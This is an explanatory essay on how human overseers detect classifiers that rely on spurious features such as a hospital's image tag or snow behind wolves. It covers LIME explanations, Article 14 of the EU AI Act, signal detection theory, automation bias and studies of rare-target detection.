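# How people detect that a model relies on spurious features

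## Spurious features, explanations and the overseer's task

A classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories. It can put an input in the right category for a reason that has nothing to do with the category. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. The engineer does not know that the model relies on a tag the hospital puts on its images.

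Ordinary testing would not help her, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose half of a hospital's knee images come from patients with arthritis. The arthritis clinic tags its images and the other departments mostly do not, so the tag appears on 95 per cent of the images with arthritis and 5 per cent of the rest. A model that answers "arthritis" whenever the tag is present is right 95 per cent of the time. Developers usually hold back part of their data to test the finished model, but these images come from the same departments, so the model scores about 95 per cent again. A model that had learned to measure the gap between the bones could get the same score. A larger test set would only make the figure more precise. The difference appears when the tag model is used at a second hospital that tags every image. It answers "arthritis" for everyone, so if half the patients are healthy,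 it is wrong about half of them.

According to Adebayo and colleagues, Badgeley and colleagues showed in 2019 that a real model for detecting hip fractures relied on the type of scanner. The test score does not reveal this kind of reliance, so detecting it depends largely on the overseer, the person who must judge a model or its outputs and can reject them. Overseers often work with an explanation of the model's output, hoping it will show that the model relied on the tag or the scanner.

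### Cues, spurious features and proxies

A cue is any property of an input that a model could use, such as a word in a job application, an object in a photograph or the blur of its background. A spurious feature, such as the hospital's tag, is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to what the task is about.

Statistics can establish that a model relies on a cue, but not that the cue is spurious. An engineer who suspects the tag can add it to images that the model classes as healthy and count how many answers change. But if she could narrow the gap between the bones in the same images, a sound model's answers would change too, perhaps just as often. She needs medical knowledge to tell the two cases apart, because she has to know that worn cartilage narrows the gap and that a printed tag has no effect on a knee. Adebayo and colleagues therefore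 leave it to subject experts to judge whether a signal is spurious.

Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the task. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong*, imagine a model that finds cats in video clips by giving most weight to the grass. Grass would be a good cue for a model that sorts outdoor scenes from indoor ones. They try to design warnings for five sources of error, and regard spurious correlations as by far the hardest. A program can check whether an input is unlike the training data, but no comparable check would have exposed the flaw in a system that Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to predict criminality from photographs of faces. The objection to that system is that no scientific evidence links facial features to crime, which a designer learns from the scientific literature rather than the dataset.

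Some cues are harder to classify as spurious or legitimate. If doctors send their sickest patients to a portable scanner, the type of scanner gives information about the patient's health but not about the bone. Whether a fracture model may use that information depends on what its buyers think the model does.

A proxy feature is a cue that stands in for another one. For example, the name of a women's college in a job application stands in for the applicant's gender, even after the employer has deleted the gender field. To recognise the proxy, a person has to know that the college admits only women. A proxy can also be partly relevant, because the college's name may indicate what the applicant studied and how well. This makes it easier to defend and to overlook than a hospital tag.

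### Kinds of explanation

A feature attribution scores or highlights the parts of an input that influenced the output. For an image, this is usually a heat map, also called a saliency map; for a text, it is a set of highlighted words. LIME, published in 2016, is a well-known method. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the output, but the viewer has to work out what about those parts mattered.

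A concept-based explanation shows how much a concept that a person names, such as "hospital tag", influences an answer such as "arthritis". This directly answers whether the model relies on that concept, but someone has to think of the concept first.

Counterfactual explanations show how a different input would have changed the output. For example, one might show that a refused loan application would have been approved if the applicant's gender were different. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp recommend these explanations for exposing bias, citing experimental work by Dodge and colleagues (2019) in which such comparisons on protected attributes helped users see bias.

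Another approach is to show the user similar training examples, or the training examples that most influenced the output. If all of them carry a tag, an attentive person may see the connection, but the images will also have other things in common, such as showing knees. Finally, a language model can explain its answer in ordinary sentences. These explanations are the easiest to read, but they are also outputs of the model and are not guaranteed to describe how it arrived at its answer.

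An explanation is faithful if it shows what the model used. For the tag-dependent knee model, a heat map centred on the joint would be unfaithful, but a doctor would find it more convincing than a faithful one centred on the tag, because it matches how doctors reason. An explanation's plausibility is therefore poor evidence that it is faithful. Adebayo and colleagues also found the opposite error, where feature attributions can indicate that a model relies on a spurious feature when it does not.

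Even complete and faithful information about a model may not be enough to check its answers. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp give the example of an algorithm that decides between two answers by flipping a coin. A user can understand that algorithm perfectly and still need outside information to tell whether a given answer is right.

Explanations also differ in scope. A heat map usually explains one output, whereas a concept-based score typically describes how the model treats a whole category. An overseer who judges the whole model from a sample of heat maps can miss a spurious feature, even if every heat map is faithful, because none of the sampled images contain it. Suppose the model relies on the tag but only one image in twenty carries it. If she inspects ten randomly chosen images, she has a 60 per cent chance (0.95 to the tenth power) of seeing no tagged image. With sixty images, the chance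 falls to about 5 per cent.

### Wrong outputs, wrong reasons and unfair patterns

People who ask an overseer to "catch errors" may mean wrong outputs, wrong reasons for outputs, or unfair patterns across many outputs. The hypothetical cases below show that each can occur without the others.

| Invented case | Wrong output? | Wrong reason? | Unfair pattern? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knee model relies on the gap between the bones and misses arthritis in a patient who bent the knee during the X-ray. Such misses are as common among men as among women. | Yes | No | No |
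| A knee model relies on the hospital's tag and correctly reports arthritis. The tag is as common on men's images as on women's, and so are the model's errors. | No | Yes | No |
| A loan model relies on income and debts, and all its forecasts of who would repay are correct. It approves 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women. | No | No | Yes, if fairness requires equal approval rates |

Evidence that an output is wrong differs from evidence that the model had a wrong reason for it. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp borrow a distinction from the theory of knowledge between rebutting evidence, which counts against a conclusion, and undercutting evidence, which weakens the support for it. In their example of the cat videos, a second program that detects barking rebuts the answer "cat". A heat map centred on the grass undercuts that answer, though there may still be a cat on the grass.

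The knee model illustrates undercutting numerically. We can measure how strongly an output supports a diagnosis of arthritis by dividing the probability of that output if the patient has arthritis by its probability if the patient does not. At the first hospital, this ratio is 0.95 / 0.05, or 19, for the answer "arthritis". If half the patients have arthritis, that answer raises the probability for a given patient from 50 to 95 per cent. At the second hospital, every image carries the tag, so the model answers "arthritis" whatever the state of the knee. The ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50 per cent. An overseer who discovers the tag therefore has no evidence from the model about whether this patient is healthy, and must examine the knee herself.

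Detecting unfairness raises a further difficulty because someone has to choose a standard of fairness. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, stress this need and treat inaccurate and unfair outputs as separate targets of detection. The loan model in the table fails a standard of equal approval rates but meets one of equal error rates, since it makes no errors. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp concede that a biased output is not automatically incorrect. They still count signs of bias as grounds for doubting an output, arguing that attributes such as gender or nationality seldom cause what the system is meant to predict. This argument is reasonable for a model that uses gender or a proxy for it, but it does not apply to the loan model, which uses neither.

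### Case decisions and approval decisions

An overseer makes a case decision when she accepts or overrides one output, and an approval decision when she judges whether anyone should use the model at all. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (*Keeping an Eye on AI*, 2026) similarly distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an error in one patient's report, from systemic oversight, in which people follow a system's behaviour over many cases and may retrain or redesign it. One person can do both, as when a radiologist overrides an output and also reports that the mistake keeps recurring.

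Discovering that a model relies on a spurious feature can call for opposite responses when judging a single output and when deciding whether to approve the model. Rejecting a wrong recommendation is a corrective override, and rejecting a right one is a detrimental override. When the knee model correctly reports arthritis because of the tag, an overseer who reverses the diagnosis commits a detrimental override and harms the patient. If her task is to approve the model for use in other hospitals, its reliance on the tag is a strong reason to refuse. An experiment that counts only corrective overrides will therefore miss some overseers who have understood the model's fault.

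A person who only decides individual cases can miss unfair patterns, because an approval rate can't be seen from a single loan refusal. Gaube and colleagues assign monitoring fairness between groups to longer-term oversight, which uses data from days or weeks of decisions.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law has made overseers part of the safety arrangements for what it classes as high-risk AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives software that sorts CVs and systems that score applicants for credit as examples. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the company that provides such a system must supply it in a form that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

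- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output in place of one's own search for evidence
- interpret the output correctly, with the interpretation tools available
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system, with a stop button or something similar.

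The list covers decisions about individual cases well but is less clear on reasons. It does not expressly require that an overseer be able to tell which cues produced an output, although a generous reading of "limitations" or "interpret" would include that. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) criticised a near-final version of the article as vague and uneven, and pointed out that its list of abilities leaves out the system's input. This omission matters for spurious features because the tag is in the input.

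Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, set the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems in use before those dates must comply only if their design changes significantly, except those intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated to October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

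### The four steps from explanation to action

Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a search for warning signs, that is, for information available to the overseer that suggests a fault in the model. The information has to be available, the overseer has to detect it, and she has to interpret it correctly before she can sensibly intervene. Applied to a spurious feature, this gives four steps: the feature is shown, noticed, judged irrelevant and acted on. Each step depends on the ones before it, so the chance that an explanation leads to the right action is a product:

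P(success) = P(shown) × P(noticed, if shown) × P(judged irrelevant, if noticed) × P(acted on, if judged irrelevant)

If each of the four steps succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the whole sequence succeeds 41 per cent of the time. A low overall success rate is not enough to identify which steps are failing, and different steps need very different remedies.

The overseer will not see the tag highlighted if the explanation is unfaithful, or if they happen to inspect only images without tags. Even when the tag is highlighted on the screen, they may miss it because they are short of time or are studying the joint. They may also notice the bright patch over the tag but assume that it marks a clinically useful detail, an error of judgement that a better heat map would not fix.

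To act, an overseer needs authority, a workable option and the will to use them. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's objections by default. They also suggest that overseers who must file a report after every override may accept an output when they doubt they could justify rejecting it.

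## What human-factors research says about people who supervise machines

Human factors is the study of how people work with machines. Its researchers watched pilots and plant operators supervise automated equipment long before anyone had to supervise a classifier. They often measure such work with signal detection theory, which treats how well a person tells faulty cases from sound ones separately from how readily that person objects. An overseer who objects to every model will reject the tag-dependent knee model even without noticing the tag.

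### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty models that the overseer objects to, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound models that she objects to. If she judges single outputs instead, a corrective override is a hit and a detrimental override is a false alarm.

The theory assumes that every model gives her some amount of evidence of a fault. The amount varies from model to model along a bell curve, and faulty models give more of it on average. She objects when the evidence passes her threshold. Two measures describe her performance:

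d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average evidence from faulty models and from sound ones, in standard deviations. Someone who guesses has a d′ of 0. The criterion, c, is the distance of a person's threshold from the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means that the person needs more evidence before calling a model faulty.

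Suppose an overseer objects to 80 per cent of faulty models and 20 per cent of sound ones. Her d′ is 0.84 + 0.84, or 1.68, and her criterion is 0. A colleague with the same d′ but a criterion of 1 objects to 44 per cent of faulty models and 3 per cent of sound ones. An experiment that counted only the faults each of them caught would make the colleague look far less perceptive, though he is just as able to tell faulty models from sound ones. A low d′ and a high criterion may also need different remedies. A clearer explanation of the model's outputs might raise a low d′, whereas a high criterion may result from working for a manager who dislikes delays.

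Langer and colleagues apply signal detection theory to people overseeing AI, and give examples of features of the task, the system and the person that may affect sensitivity or the criterion. They also apply the theory to unfair outputs. In the loan model described earlier, the standard of fairness would determine whether an objection is a hit or a false alarm.

*Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* describes two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI system had extracted. What they learned before the task and how the screen presented the information affected how well they caught errors.

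### Rare faults

If the overseer with a d′ of 1.68 and a criterion of 0 reviews 1,000 models, 20 of them faulty, she objects to 16 of the faulty models and 196 of the 980 sound ones. Only 16 of her 212 objections, about 7.5 per cent, are justified.

That is twelve unjustified objections for every justified one. Each unjustified objection takes up the developers' time, and after repeatedly finding nothing they will start to discount her warnings, much as operators ignore an alarm that keeps going off falsely. She can improve the ratio by demanding more evidence before she objects, but then she will miss more faults. The table gives the expected numbers for three criteria, all with the same d′.

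| Criterion | Faulty models caught, of 20 | Sound models objected to, of 980 | Share of objections that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.0 | 196.0 | 7.5% |
| 1 | 8.7 | 32.1 | 21% |
| 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 64% |

A criterion of 2.3 gives the fewest mistakes, about 19, while approving every model without inspecting it would give 20. If her employer treats all mistakes as equally bad, the overseer therefore has almost no reason to inspect the models. A criterion of 0 is best only if missing a faulty model is 49 times as bad as objecting to a sound one. That may well be true of a diagnostic model that many hospitals will use, but someone has to tell the overseer how much worse a miss is.

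Screening models before they reach the reviewer also helps. Without screening, she would need a d′ of about 3.0 for half of her objections to be correct while still catching 80 per cent of the faulty models. If a quick automatic test first removed enough sound models that one in five of those left was faulty, her current d′ would be enough.

Experiments confirm that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 visual search study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the trials contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. Some of these misses are hasty key presses, which people correct if they can change their last response. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that the effect also occurs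 outside the laboratory, in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards.

People miss extremely rare targets much more often. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes data from a game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. The study behind these figures, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), found that detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency. Mitroff, one of the researchers, pointed out that cancer may be present in one mammogram in a hundred, while any particular marker of it is ten times rarer. Similarly, even if many models rely on spurious features, an overseer will probably see any particular one,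 such as a hospital's tag, only rarely, and perhaps just once in her career.

Attempts to help people detect rare targets have mostly failed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including adding a second searcher and forcing people to respond more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that improved detection was inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback. The bursts also increased false alarms, so people may have found more targets because they became more willing to report one, without getting better at telling targets from non-targets.

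Older research on vigilance used brief signals, which observers missed for good if their minds wandered. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in medical screening, the image stays in view until the expert moves on. A heat map also stays in view, so an overseer who misses a highlighted tag has probably stopped searching too soon, or has seen the highlight and dismissed it.

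### Supervising a machine that is usually right

At the first hospital, the knee model that relies on the tag is right 95 per cent of the time, month after month. Such steady performance can make people less watchful. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people complete four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to notice when the routine failed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

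When people had other tasks to do, those monitoring an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures after about 20 minutes than those whose routine varied in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. Complacency in this sense depends on what else a person has to do. A radiologist who must read her own images while supervising a model also has to divide her attention, whereas a reviewer whose whole job is to approve or reject the model may be less prone to complacency.

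Automation bias involves two kinds of mistake. A person makes an omission error when she overlooks a problem because the machine did not report it, and a commission error when she follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that she published with Mosier and Burdick in 1999. Eighty students performed a simulated flying task with 100 events that required attention, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

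The aid gave no alert for six events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at 82 per cent when it was 94 per cent, so overconfidence in the aid does not explain their commission errors. These errors were more closely related to a feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task (a correlation of 0.66). A person overseeing a model may also stop checking it despite knowing that it can be wrong.

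Another experiment in Skitka's report tested ways to reduce these errors with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Some were told they must verify the aid's directives, and some saw the word "Verify" beside each one. Neither measure reduced errors. Adding a second crew member didn't either, though that person also had multiplication problems to solve. Only training about the two kinds of error helped. Students who received it followed 2.59 of six wrong directives on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they made just as many omission errors. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act expects overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Such awareness may well make them less likely to follow a wrong output, but in this experiment it did not help students find problems the aid had not reported.

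The lack of a warning matters particularly for spurious features, because no model issues one when it relies on a hospital's tag. The students in the simulation also had gauges that were always right, while people who oversee classifiers often have no such reliable source of information.

Students still did better with the aid, responding correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 without it. Based on these averages, the advantage would disappear once the aid failed on about a fifth of events, if people kept behaving the same way. By comparison, the knee model fails on half of its cases when used at the hospital that tags every image.

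People may behave differently once they have seen a machine fail. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain, with the help of an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the experimenters explained why the aid might err. Students who were given the explanation trusted and relied on the aid more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

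This result complicates the hope that explanations will expose spurious features. If an explanation only makes a model's mistakes seem understandable, it may raise the overseer's criterion, so that she objects less often to sound and faulty models alike. To raise her sensitivity, it has to help her identify which cases to doubt. An explanation such as "the model answers 'arthritis' whenever a tag is present" does this because she can check for the tag, while "the model sometimes confuses other marks with disease" reassures her but is of little use. To distinguish these effects, an experiment must include both sound and faulty models and record objections to each.

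### Correlations that nobody expects

Even without a helpful explanation, an overseer might discover a spurious feature by noticing in the data that tags and diagnoses go together. Jennings, Amabile and Ross (1982), in *Informal covariation assessment*, asked how well laypeople assess such relationships, including ones they had no theory about.

In one test reported in *Prediction and judgment as indicators of sensitivity to covariation of continuous variables* (Well, Boyce and colleagues, 1988), people studied ten pairs of numbers and rated the strength of the relationship from 0 to 100. They rated a correlation of 0.4 in the lowest 10 to 15 points of the scale, and their average rating did not reach the midpoint until the correlation approached 0.85. The ratings roughly followed the formula 100 × (1 − √(1 − r²)), where r is the correlation.

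Suppose that, in the knee model's data, a tag appears on 70 per cent of images with arthritis and 30 per cent of those without, and that the two groups are the same size. The correlation between tag and diagnosis is then 0.4, and a model that used only the tag would be right 70 per cent of the time. If people judge images as they judge pairs of numbers, someone looking through the collection would hardly notice a connection.

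Low ratings are not necessarily wrong, however, because a scale of "strength" has no natural unit. Statisticians often use r² instead of r, and a correlation of 0.4 gives an r² of only 0.16. Well and colleagues therefore compared ratings with predictions. They showed 40 students 60 pairs of figures for each of three imaginary companies. Each pair gave an employee's commuting distance and work efficiency. Half of the students predicted efficiency from distance for the last 30 pairs before they rated the relationship, and the others only looked at the pairs.

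The students who only looked rated a correlation of 0.1 at 30 on average and a correlation of 0.6 at 33, which is not a reliable difference. The predictions were much better. When the best prediction would change by 0.6 points per unit of distance, the students' predictions changed by 0.65 on average, and when it would change by 0.9, theirs changed by 0.81. People can evidently use a relationship they cannot describe. Likewise, an overseer who has watched a model for some time may be able to predict its answers before she can say that it relies on the tag.

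Expecting no relationship makes detection harder still. In *Effects of Expectancy on Assessing Covariation in Data*, Billman, Bornstein and Richards (1992) gave 48 students invented research data with correlations of −0.5, 0 or 0.5. The students expected some pairs of variables to be positively related, some to be negatively related and some to be unrelated, and had no opinion about others. They judged best when they had no opinion. When they expected a relationship in one direction, their ratings leaned that way, but they could still tell different correlations apart. They showed essentially no ability to tell them apart when they believed that the variables were unrelated.

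A doctor reviewing the knee model is in a position much like that last condition. She needs medical knowledge to judge the tag irrelevant, but that knowledge may keep her from noticing that tags and diagnoses go together in the data. The students were reading columns of 15 numbers rather than X-rays, so the size of the effect in a hospital is uncertain. Still, the finding is a good reason to show her the tag in an explanation instead of expecting her to find the pattern.

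### From warning signs to intervention

Egon Brunswik's lens model, which he set out in the 1950s, describes judgements about things that a person cannot observe directly. An overseer cannot see whether a model relies on a spurious feature. She has to infer it from warning signs such as a strange heat map or a run of errors at one hospital. Her success depends on how closely the signs are related to the fault and on how she weighs them. In a simple linear version, the correlation between her judgements and the truth is approximately:

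achievement = Rₑ × G × Rₛ

Rₑ is how well the best possible weighting of the signs would predict the truth. G is how closely her weighting matches the best one, and Rₛ is how consistently she applies her own. The commuting experiment gives a rough check of the formula. The students had only one number to weigh, so G is 1. When the correlation between distance and efficiency was 0.6, their consistency was 0.74, so the formula gives 0.44, and they achieved 0.38. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives 0.80, and they achieved 0.78. Much of their shortfall came from applying a sound rule inconsistently.

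Rₑ limits how well an overseer can perform, and training cannot raise that limit. For example, greater skill will not help an overseer who sees only the knee model's test score at the first hospital.

Gaube and colleagues draw on the lens model and signal detection theory when they require, as described earlier, that warning signs be available, detected and correctly interpreted. The signs they list include outputs that break the rules of the field, disagreement with an outside benchmark, and indications that the model is working under conditions unlike those in its training. Poorly designed screens and short viewing times make the signs harder to detect. Interpretation depends partly on the overseer's beliefs and on the consequences she expects from a mistaken intervention, so the pressures that raise her criterion affect this step.

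According to Gaube and colleagues, people can intervene only if they have the authority, will and skill to act, understand the situation correctly, and have an action available that is feasible given its effort, delay, expense and risk. A hospital may authorise a radiologist to override the knee model, for example, but give her too little time per image to form her own opinion.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, observed something similar in four workshops with specialists in computer science and psychology. The participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as learning the system's strengths and weaknesses to find undeserved points.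 The workshops recorded a small number of people's opinions of the work and do not establish which approach catches the most errors.

Several people can share the work of oversight. Gaube and colleagues add a compliance layer, whose staff enforce legal and contractual obligations, to the real-time and systemic oversight described earlier. If the knee model moved to the second hospital, the three layers might work as follows.

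| Layer | What someone could notice | What that person could do |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | A radiologist sees a healthy knee that the model has labelled "arthritis". | Correct the report and flag the case. |
| Systemic | A developer sees that the model calls every patient at the new hospital arthritic. | Trace the cause and retrain the model. |
| Compliance | A compliance officer finds patients' complaints about wrong diagnoses. | Require the retraining. |

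The developer is by far the most likely to find the tag, because the pattern is visible only across many patients. But the radiologist may see the first healthy knee weeks earlier, so the arrangement depends on her report reaching someone who will look for a pattern.

Adding people can also weaken oversight. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. In Skitka's experiment, adding a second crew member brought no improvement. The framework, which came out of a 2025 seminar, documents who does what, and its creators have tried it on four fields, including hiring and medical diagnosis. It is not yet known whether organisations that adopt it catch more faults.

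### Whether oversight rules ask for the impossible

Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that such policies assume, without examination, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. According to Sterz and colleagues, he analysed 41 policy documents from around the world and found too little evidence that people and algorithms together decide better than either would alone. Training and confidence scores have helped in some studies, but inconsistently. Critics also fear that a human overseer lends legitimacy to a flawed system. Gaube and colleagues, citing a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, similarly worry that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means of doing so.

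Sterz and colleagues accept much of the criticism but give four conditions that must be met for oversight to work. The overseer needs causal power, meaning she can change what the system does or what follows from it. She needs epistemic access, or sufficient knowledge of the risk and of what would reduce it. She needs self-control, which includes being able to keep her attention on the task. As an example of its absence, they describe a job supervising self-driving vehicles that is so dull that anyone's mind would wander. She also needs fitting intentions, meaning she must want to reduce the risk. They also cite cases where operators did catch a system's errors.

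Skitka's students are a hard test for this list. They had working buttons and gauges that were always right, and they knew that the aid could fail, but they still followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions. Sterz and colleagues could fairly reply that a student who did not look at the gauge lacked epistemic access at that moment, or lacked control of her attention, but this makes the conditions hard to verify in advance. An employer can check that a stop button works and that an explanation is on the screen, but needs a trial to find out whether the overseer will look at the right part of the explanation when busy.

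The two positions are closer than they seem. Green wants institutions to show that people can oversee a particular system before relying on their oversight, and institutions can use the four conditions to decide what to examine when a trial goes badly. Regulators have also begun to describe oversight by its results. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines effective oversight as human involvement that has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, as opposed to a merely symbolic role.

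When faults are rare, it is hard to measure how well overseers catch them. If 1 model in 50 is faulty, a realistic study with 100 models contains about two faulty ones, far too few to estimate a hit rate, and including 20 would take 1,000 models. Researchers can get enough cases by making half of the models faulty. But Wolfe and colleagues' participants missed far fewer targets when half of the trials contained one, so overseers in such a study will probably catch a larger share of faults than they would at work.

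## The husky and wolf experiment of 2016

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) described one of the first experiments to test whether explanations expose a spurious feature. They deliberately trained a single faulty classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it. The researchers asked students whether they trusted the classifier, first without explanations and then with explanations from LIME, a feature attribution method introduced in the paper. Nearly all the students worked out that the classifier might be using the snow, but several details of the design made this easier than it usually is for an overseer.

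### How LIME explains an output

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It is local because it describes how a model behaves close to one particular input. It is model-agnostic because it needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any classifier. For a photograph that a model has labelled "wolf", the steps are:

1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. (In a text, the parts are words.)
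2. Make many altered copies, greying out a random selection of patches in each.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the probability it gives for "wolf".
4. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts these probabilities from the patches that are still visible, using at most K patches.
6. Show the user the patches with the largest terms in the formula.

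Suppose a photograph has only two patches, the snow and the animal. The model gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9 for the whole photograph, 0.8 with the animal greyed out, 0.2 with the snow greyed out and 0.1 with both greyed out. The formula 0.1 + 0.7 × snow + 0.1 × animal reproduces all four numbers, where each variable is 1 if its patch is visible and 0 if it is greyed out. With K set to 1, LIME would highlight only the snow.

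In general no formula fits perfectly, and LIME looks for the best compromise:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here x is the original input, f is the model, and g is a candidate from G, the set of linear formulas. Each altered copy appears in the sum both as z, the image given to the model, and as z′, a list of ones and zeros recording which patches are visible. L is the formula's total squared error, with each copy weighted by its closeness to the original, πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is the distance between the two and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. The penalty Ω keeps the explanation short. In the experiments it is infinite for formulas with more than K terms and zero for the rest. Finding the best K patches exactly would take too long, so LIME selects them approximately with a standard method called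 the lasso, then calculates their coefficients by least squares.

Because LIME removes several parts of an image at once, it can find cues that a method removing one part at a time would miss. If there is snow on both sides of the animal, for example, greying out only one side may not change the model's prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness on models that used at most ten words to classify any product review, so that they knew which words mattered. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90 per cent of those words.

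However, LIME's patches cannot represent every cue. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tint covers the whole image, so no selection of patches explains the label. A linear formula may also fit badly when the effect of one patch depends on another, although LIME can estimate the misfit and report it to the user. Researchers have since developed many variants, but the 2025 survey *Which LIME should I trust?* found no established standard for evaluating them. Developers often compare a new variant only with the original.

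### Choosing which outputs to show

An overseer who has to approve a model cannot read an explanation of every output. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added submodular pick, a procedure that chooses a small set of cases covering as many important parts as possible. It starts from a table W, in which Wᵢⱼ is the size of the term for word j in the explanation of document i. The importance of a word is

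Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ)

A word with a term of 0.25 in 100 explanations has an importance of 5, and a word with the same term in four explanations has an importance of 1. The value of a set of documents is the total importance of all words that appear in at least one of their explanations. The procedure adds one document at a time, always the one that raises the total most. Each word counts only once, so this favours documents whose explanations contain new words. The total is guaranteed to reach at least 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of the highest possible.

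A reviewer who looks at ten random X-rays may see none with a hospital's tag. Submodular pick addresses this problem by favoring cases that add something new, so it would tend to choose a tagged image early. But the 2016 version works only for text, because the word "host" is the same in every document, while a patch in one photograph has no counterpart in the next. Ribeiro and colleagues left that problem for future work. The procedure also needs an explanation of every case before it can choose. LIME then took ten minutes per photograph for a large network, so explaining 1,000 photographs would have taken a week.

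In a simulation, Ribeiro and colleagues added ten meaningless features to product reviews. These features predicted the label in the training and validation data but not in the test data. A program simulating the user then chose between two models based on their explanations. Its choices were most accurate with LIME and submodular pick, especially when it saw only a few cases. The program identified every meaningless feature that appeared in an explanation and treated it as untrustworthy. The simulation therefore tested whether the explanations showed the spurious features, on the assumption that a person would notice them and judge them irrelevant.

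### The students and the snow

For the experiment with people, Ribeiro and colleagues hand-picked 20 training photographs with snow behind every wolf and none of the huskies. They trained a simple classifier on visual features from an early layer of Google's image network Inception. On 60 further photographs, the classifier labelled the animal "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

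The 27 participants were graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Each saw ten of the classifier's predictions, eight of them correct. The two mistakes were a wolf without snow, labelled "husky", and a husky in snow, labelled "wolf". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent.

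| Students, of 27 | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 | 3 |
| Mentioned the snow | 12 | 25 |

The sample is small, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge, but chance is a poor explanation for the rise in mentions of snow. At least 13 students began to mention it and at most two stopped. If a change in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur in at most about 2 of 1,000 experiments. The fall in trust is less certain, since the same calculation gives between 2 and 9 in 100, depending on how many students switched each way.

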